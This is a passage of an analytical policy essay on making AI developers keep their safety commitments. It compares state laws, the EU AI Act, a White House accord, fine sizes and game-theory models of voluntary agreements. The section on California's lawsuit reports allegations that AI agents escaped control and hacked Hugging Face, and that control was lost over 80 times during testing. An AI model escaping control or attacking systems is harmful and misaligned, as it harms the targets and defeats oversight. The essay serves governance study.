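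The auditor takes part of the judgement away from the developer, which none of the voluntary frameworks did reliably. But the developer hires the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, much as a heavily polluting plant could pass a Responsible Care audit.

### The European Union's duties and the White House accord

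The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce the risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can run its own tests, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

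Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. The Act's broad duties are harder to evade than a list of promises, but they may also be harder to enforce. To punish a developer for doing too little about a risk, the European Commission has to show how much would have been enough, and researchers often disagree about that.

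The US federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a board committee would then review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

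The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to some deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same day. The deadlines make the accord somewhat more specific, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet every deadline with weak standards, and it faces no penalty for missing one.

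| Instrument | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation | In force |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same, with faster reports | New state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
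| **Illinois SB 315** | Much the same, plus audits | Auditor, state agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act** | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| **White House accord** | Internal controls, audits and board review | Hired auditor and the company's own board | None | First deadline on 31 December |

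The accord could still influence the companies if they expect a law to follow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. British producers of milk drinks beat their voluntary sugar target while the Treasury was deciding whether to tax the drinks. But the threat of a law has to be believable, and the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation.

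### Enforcing a framework that the developer wrote

Under the state laws, a developer writes and publishes its own framework, and the state can then penalise the developer for breaking it. Because the developer wrote the promises itself, it should understand them, believe that it can keep them and have less reason to resent them. In Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's experiment, the same fine had more effect when a group had chosen it. Engineers may likewise follow a testing rule more willingly if they helped to write it than if legislators wrote it for them.

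The arrangement also suits a technology that legislators don't understand well. A statute that named particular tests could be out of date within months, while a company can revise its framework whenever it finds a better test. Under SB 53, a developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

However, SB 53 lets a developer remove an inconvenient promise, explain why, and then comply with the new text. The law therefore deters developers from breaking a promise much more than from withdrawing it. It would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as long as the company gave its reasons. The duty to explain does add some embarrassment, and it gives journalists a dated record of each withdrawn promise.

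A developer also has a reason to leave demanding promises out of its enforceable framework, because a fine too small to make it keep an expensive promise can still deter it from making one. Suppose a company is considering whether to promise an extra safety test that it expects to miss one year in twenty. If it puts the promise in the framework, it can expect to lose an average of up to $50,000 a year in fines, plus legal fees. If it makes the same promise in a blog post, it gets most of the praise without that liability.

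In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of that law and others. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses risks from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models that escape human control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

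Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. It wants to set ambitious goals that it might miss, and it would set fewer of them if every miss could lead to a fine. But a promise in the voluntary policy, such as the promise to delay a highly capable model under certain conditions, doesn't become enforceable under SB 53 merely because Anthropic published it. The company decides which promises go into which document, so it has an incentive to put those it might miss in the voluntary policy. Anthropic may have put a good deal into the compliance framework anyway, and nobody can say what a single document would have contained. But the incentive will grow if legislators raise the fines without also setting a minimum for what a framework must promise.

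Legislators could reduce this problem in several ways. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require certain safeguards in every framework. An auditor could judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it. A law could also make developers wait several months before weakening a promise, so that they couldn't drop a test just as it became expensive. The European Act avoids part of the problem because developers must reduce systemic risks even if their frameworks are thin.

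### What a fine costs and what a breach earns

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate it took in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, about every 11 minutes. By the end of July the rate had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which shortens the time to about 8 minutes. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for repeated violations equals about 24 minutes of revenue at the higher rate.

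A European fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size, or $1.95 billion at Anthropic's July rate. But the Act uses revenue from the previous financial year, which makes the fine smaller relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company. If Anthropic's revenue last year was a fifth of the July rate, the maximum fine falls to $390 million, or about two days of revenue at that rate.

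These comparisons show how small the state fines are, but revenue isn't what a developer gains by breaking a rule. A company that skips a test would have received most of its revenue anyway, from models already on sale. It gains only the extra profit from releasing the new one sooner. Suppose the test takes three weeks, the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. At $65 billion a year, skipping the test earns

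$65 billion × 3/52 × 0.10 × 0.40 = $150 million.

If the authorities catch one in four such breaches, the fine has to exceed $600 million to deter them. The state fines are far too small. The European maximum would be large enough if turnover had stayed at the July rate for a full year, but not if the Commission had to use the previous year's lower turnover.

The real gain could be much larger if an early release decided who led the market. It could also be negative, since an untested model might harm customers and bring lawsuits.

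Small fines can be enough to enforce duties that cost little to meet. If a developer would save $200,000 by not writing a required report, a $1 million penalty deters it even when the state notices only one missing report in four, and in practice the state should notice nearly all of them. SB 53 may therefore work well at making companies publish documents but poorly at making them delay products. Courts could strengthen the law's effect by treating one episode as many violations, but a developer can't know in advance how courts will count them.

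### Old laws applied to new promises

Prosecutors can also use laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his two claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a whole community.

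The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

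If the state wins, companies will know that a public statement about safety can bind them even if they called it voluntary. The basic penalty is small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies would cost $400,000 in total. But the state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, an amount that would grow with the gain, as a deterrent should.

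Prosecutions for misleading statements could lead companies to say less. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid liability by staying silent. Laws against misleading statements and laws requiring disclosure therefore work better together. Still, a company can use vague wording, and SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

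California has also had trouble finding out what happened. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents and answering subpoenas largely with public material. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If a state with subpoena power struggles to get this information, competitors that rely on each other's announcements will probably know even less.

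### Calls for a joint slowdown

While states were passing these laws, employees of AI companies began to ask for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Employees who own shares in their company could lose money from a slowdown, so their warnings deserve more weight than similar warnings from people with nothing at stake. A letter doesn't bind an employer, but a company that ignores it may lose some of its best researchers.

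In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

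Musk's post does not oblige xAI to do anything. Anthropic's promise on evaluators is an unconditional pledge, because it applies whatever competitors do. OpenAI's promise to match it is closer to a conditional commitment, but neither company would owe anything if it stopped keeping its promise. Nobody has promised to slow AI development by a stated amount if named rivals do the same.

The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to keep, because reputation deters cheating better when a breach can't stay hidden. How much they help depends on whether they can see unreleased models, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and what happens if the company asks them to leave.

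Even companies that are willing to hold back their products face a legal obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to do so is generally suspect under competition law. The chemical industry cited the same difficulty to explain why it could not punish members. A law that requires every developer to wait for the same test avoids the problem, because the companies obey a rule instead of making a private deal. A developer that wants to slow down therefore has another reason to ask for legislation.

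OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but changed its position after the attack on Hugging Face. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request is plausibly sincere, because OpenAI had to improve its safeguards anyway and a stricter law would make its competitors pay for them too. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would support a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals.

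Rather than wait for an agreement, a coalition of consumer and online safety groups sued five leading AI companies in November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If a court ordered all five to stop, at least none of them would have to pause alone, but every other developer would be free to catch up.

### Objections to binding rules

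Opponents argue that strict rules would help foreign competitors, above all Chinese ones. The argument is strong against a long pause that applies only to American companies. It is much weaker against the existing laws, since writing a framework and reporting an incident take little time. If complying delayed a model by a week, a developer with a three-month lead would lose about 8 per cent of it. The European Act also covers foreign developers that sell in Europe, but it is harder to enforce against a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and has no European business to lose.

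Another objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, because the company couldn't define its own higher safety levels years in advance. The objection is strongest against rules that would fix a particular safeguard for a long time. It is weaker against reporting duties, which are useful because we know so little. A law can also provide for revision, as SB 53 does by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

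Large companies may also use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting them build an anti-competitive "moat". The state laws reduce this risk by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the heavier duties, but smaller companies above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage. An audit costing $2 million would take 0.4 per cent of revenue from a company just above the threshold, but only 0.003 per cent from one with $65 billion. The exemption also creates a safety risk, because a well-funded company could train a dangerous model before it has much revenue.

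The Trump administration opposes most of these restraints. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). Their support for a voluntary system is weak evidence that they would accept a compulsory one. The president's order against state laws creates uncertainty, although only Congress or the courts can override those laws. Illinois prepared for a change of policy by letting developers meet some of its rules by complying with federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

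The administration's opposition doesn't extend to existing laws, which Trump and Ferguson both say they will enforce strictly. Ferguson has opened an investigation into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. A company that signed the accord and ignored it might therefore face a charge of deceiving the public, if it had described its controls in enough detail for the FTC to show that they didn't exist.

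### When voluntary agreements do better than regulation

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) makes a theoretical case against regulating all developers in the same way. It models a race in which teams that take risks move faster. In this model, punishing every risky team can leave society worse off, and a voluntary agreement to act safely, with punishment for signatories who break it, leads to good outcomes across the short races it covers.

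A simplified version with two developers shows why. The winner of each race gets a prize worth 1. A careless developer can run three races in the time a careful one needs for two, but its product fails with probability *r* and then earns nothing. If both are careful, each can expect ½ per careful race. If both are careless, each can expect

½ × 1.5 × (1 − *r*)

in the same time. If only one is careless, it wins every race and expects 1.5 × (1 − *r*), while the other gets nothing.

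| Probability of failure | Each, if both are careful | Each, if both are careless | A developer that is careless alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| **80%** | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

At a risk of 50 per cent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would sign an agreement to be careful if it took effect only once both had signed, and a guaranteed penalty of more than 0.25 for breaking it would make them keep it. At 80 per cent, neither would want to break such an agreement, so they need only coordinate. At 20 per cent, both do better by being careless, and a regulator that fined them for carelessness would leave each of them 0.1 worse off. A voluntary agreement avoids this mistake because neither developer would sign it, so the regulator doesn't have to know the risk as long as the developers do.

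This supports voluntary agreements only if breaking them brings a penalty. The White House accord doesn't meet that condition. SB 53 comes closer because it punishes developers for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. In the model, though, each signatory promises to be safe and can't later decide that safety requires less.

The balance of power between regulators and developers also depends on who reports on them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova et al., 2025) adds journalists and commentators to a similar model. It finds that the media can act as a soft form of regulation by investigating developers or regulators, but that good reporting has to be worth the effort for the people who produce it. California is still trying to obtain details of OpenAI's incidents, which suggests how much effort that can take.

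The case for voluntary agreements weakens further when failure harms people outside the race. Suppose the public also loses 2 from each failure in the simplified version. At a 20 per cent risk, the two careless developers together earn 1.2, but the public loses 1.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, which leaves a total of 0.6. If both were careful, the total would be 1. A rule that made them careful would therefore leave society better off, but neither developer would sign a voluntary agreement, because each still earns more when both are careless. They would sign only if somebody made them pay for the harm to the public, or gave each of them more than the 0.1 it would lose if both were careful.
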